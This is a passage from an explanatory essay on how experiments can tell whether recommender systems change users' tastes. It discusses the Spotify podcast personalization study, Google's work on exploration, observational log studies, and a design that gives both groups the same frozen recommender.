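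An experimenter could separate discovery from an acquired taste by varying the order of films. Each participant would watch the same six Korean thrillers, but a random half would see one particular thriller first and the other half would see it last. If people only discover what they like, that thriller should get about the same rating in both groups. A higher rating from those who saw it last would suggest that the earlier films had changed their taste, or had taught them to notice things they enjoy in such films. The experimenter would still need to allow for satiation and for changes in how people use the rating scale.

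### Personalized podcasts on Spotify

In *The Engagement-Diversity Connection*, Holtz, Carterette and colleagues studied 852,937 Spotify subscribers in 17 countries who had never played a podcast on the service. For two weeks in spring 2019, all of them had a row of ten suggestions called "Podcasts to Try" near the top of the app's home page. For one group, a neural network chose the podcasts based on each person's music history and demographic details. The control group saw the ten most popular podcasts among people of the same gender, age group and country. The lists did not change during the experiment, and the row disappeared once someone had played or followed a podcast.

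Personalization increased the share of people who played a podcast from 4.8% to 6.5%, and the number of plays per person by 29%. To measure the variety in each person's listening, Holtz and colleagues used Shannon entropy,

$$h=-\sum_c s_c\ln s_c,$$

where $s_c$ is the share of a person's listening in category $c$. Entropy is 0 for someone who listens only to comedy and about 0.69 for someone who divides her time equally between comedy and true crime. Among people who played at least one podcast, it was 11.5% lower in the personalized group. Because personalization also affected who started listening, this comparison mixes two kinds of people. Holtz and colleagues therefore made a separate estimate for those who would have listened with either list, and found a similar fall of 11.3%.

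The fall could have occurred without people narrowing their interests. Those who listened to podcasts played only about one and a half on average, so much of the measured variety came from individual podcasts that belonged to several categories. Someone who plays only a podcast with four category labels has an entropy of 1.39, because each play is split equally among the four categories, while someone who plays only a podcast with one label has an entropy of 0. Holtz and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell how much of the fall occurred because personalized lists led people to podcasts with fewer labels.

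Differences *between* listeners grew. A measure of how far each person's mix of categories was from the group average rose by 6%, from 0.710 to 0.753. Personalization could easily have this effect without changing anyone's taste. In the control group, all women aged 25 to 29 in one country saw the same ten podcasts. With personalization, one of them might see mostly comedy and another mostly true crime. Each would then hear less variety, and their listening would differ more.

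Plays that started outside the home page rose by 10%, and their entropy was 3.3% lower. Holtz and colleagues suggest that recommendations may affect what people seek out for themselves. In some of these plays, people were probably just continuing with what they had found on the home page. For example, someone who discovered a comedy podcast there might play the next episode from her library, outside the home page.

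Over the next two and a half months, differences between the two groups in the amount and variety of listening shrank quickly, and some disappeared, both on the home page and elsewhere in the app. Two weeks of personalized suggestions evidently did not create a large, lasting difference in behaviour. The treatment may have been too short to do so, because most people in both groups never played a podcast.

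This result differs from that of the sleep-reminder experiment, where one clip was followed by eight weeks of higher late-night use. The video platform's recommender could learn from users' responses and keep adjusting their feeds, whereas Spotify's personalized list disappeared for everyone when the experiment ended. The differing results fit the idea that much of the persistence on the video platform came from its algorithm, but they are weak evidence for it because the two experiments differed in many other ways, including the type of content and the behaviour they measured.

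### Bandit exploration on live platforms

None of these experiments randomly assigned some people to a bandit and others to a different recommender. Google researchers have tested bandit exploration on a short-video platform with billions of users. *Long-Term Value of Exploration* (Su et al., 2023) reports that ordinary experiments often find that exploration has no benefit or even reduces engagement. One difficulty is that the control group can benefit too, because if exploration reveals that people like an obscure video, the recommender can start showing it to everyone.

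Su and colleagues dealt with this by giving each group of users a separate share of the videos. They measured how exploration affected the number of videos that gained an audience, then used other experiments to link having more of these videos to users' long-term experience. Users can benefit in this way even if their tastes stay fixed, since they are more likely to find something they like when there is more to choose from.

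An earlier Google study, *Values of User Exploration in Recommender Systems* (2021), looked at exploration that tries to find new interests for each user. Among other outcomes, it measured how many casual users became regular ones. A casual user may become a regular because the recommender finds an interest she already had or because she develops a new one, and her visits look the same in both cases.

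Exploration could provide better evidence if platforms used it to measure taste. Suppose a video service fills one place in 50 with a random choice from a fixed pool, regardless of what the user has watched. By chance, some users get ten jazz videos in these places during one month and others get two. A month later, the service could compare how the two groups respond to jazz videos in the random places. A difference could not be due to the recommender choosing better jazz videos for one group, because the choice is random for both. The rest of the feed might still contain more jazz for the first group, so the comparison would measure the combined effect of the random videos and everything the recommender added in response.

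### What observational logs leave open

Records of ordinary use cover far longer periods than most experiments, but nobody randomly assigned the recommendations in them. Holtz and colleagues describe a 2020 study of Spotify logs by Anderson and colleagues, in which people's listening was more varied when they chose for themselves than when an algorithm chose. Users whose listening became more varied over time also moved away from algorithmic recommendations. Relying less on the algorithm may have broadened their tastes, or their tastes may have already been broadening, say because of a new friend, and led them to search for music themselves.

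In a 2014 study of MovieLens logs, Nguyen and colleagues found that the films recommended to users became slightly more alike over time. The narrowing was weaker for users who watched the recommended films. Users chose whether to follow the recommendations, so those who did may have been more adventurous from the start. Recommendations can also narrow while tastes stay fixed, as they did in a simulation by Chaney and colleagues.

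Another measure, Barrier-to-Exit, is how much effort a user needs to make a recommender respond to a change in her preferences. This barrier can rise as her history grows, even if her taste stays the same. For example, if a recommender averages all past ratings, someone who has rated 1,000 thrillers has to rate many more comedies to shift the average than someone who has rated ten. The measure can show that a recommender is slow to adapt to new preferences, which is a problem in its own right, but it does not show where the old preferences came from.

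### Giving both groups the same recommender

To separate changes in users from changes in the algorithm, an experimenter can give both groups the same recommender after the treatment has ended. Write $Y(u,r)$ for average viewing when users are in state $u$ and have recommender $r$. The state includes their tastes, knowledge and habits. If the treatment has changed both the users and the recommender from 0 to 1, the difference between the groups is

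$$Y(u_1,r_1)-Y(u_0,r_0)=\underbrace{Y(u_1,r_0)-Y(u_0,r_0)}_{\text{change in users}}+\underbrace{Y(u_1,r_1)-Y(u_1,r_0)}_{\text{change in recommender}}.$$

Suppose that after a campaign, treated users watch 33 minutes a day and control users watch 30. The platform then switches a random half of the treated users to the old recommender, and they watch 31 minutes. The change in users accounts for one of the three extra minutes, and the change in the recommender accounts for the other two.

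For the sleep reminder, the platform could have saved every user's profile on 28 April, the day before the campaign began. After the campaign, it would have used these saved profiles for the control group and half of the campaign group, and stopped the recommender from learning from those users' behaviour. The other half of the campaign group would have kept its updated profiles. Recommendations based on the saved profiles could still have been personal, since each profile would contain the user's history up to 28 April.

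Freezing the recommender matters because a live one would soon respond to any remaining difference between the groups. If treated users watched slightly more celebrity videos at first, it would show them more, and a small change in users would grow into a large difference in viewing. The experimenters would also need to freeze anything the recommender learns from other people, such as which videos are popular. A frozen recommender gradually goes out of date, but this affects both groups, and keeping the test to a week or two would limit the effect.

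The experiment would need a large sample, but one that is feasible for a platform with over 400 million daily users. In the week after the campaign, late-night use was 0.035 standard deviations higher in the campaign group. If a quarter of this difference came from changes in users, the experiment would need about 205,000 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting that part.

Holtz and colleagues' follow-up comes close to this design. After the experiment, Spotify briefly removed the row of podcasts from the app, then brought back the personalized version for all users in late May. Both groups saw podcasts on the home page about equally often throughout the follow-up. Holtz and colleagues do not say that Spotify froze its recommendations, so what people played during the experiment could still have influenced what they saw later. The return of the personalized row also makes the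 later weeks harder to interpret, because the groups could have become more alike as the control group caught up. The row's return cannot explain any convergence in the first half of May, before it happened.

Google has used a similar test for advertising, described in *Focusing on the Long-term* (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, 2015). Groups of users saw different ads for a while, and then all received the same treatment. Any remaining difference in how often they clicked had to come from the users having learned to pay more or less attention to ads. This shows that a large platform can run such tests, although learning to ignore ads is different from losing a taste for the advertised products.

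When a website personalizes only some sections, researchers can compare what people read in the other sections without waiting for the treatment to end. Holtz and colleagues cite an experiment on a news website by Claussen and colleagues (2019), in which personalization made people's reading less varied, even in sections that were not personalized. In those sections, the effect could not have come from a narrower selection of articles. It could still have been temporary, and readers may have looked for certain topics only because an article on the personalized page had prompted them.

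Even a perfect test with a frozen recommender would show only that the users had changed in some way. They might know more about what is available, go to bed at a different time, or skip things they like to influence later recommendations. To find out whether their tastes had changed, the platform could ask a random sample from both groups to rate probe items, then ask them again two months later with the recommender still frozen for those users.
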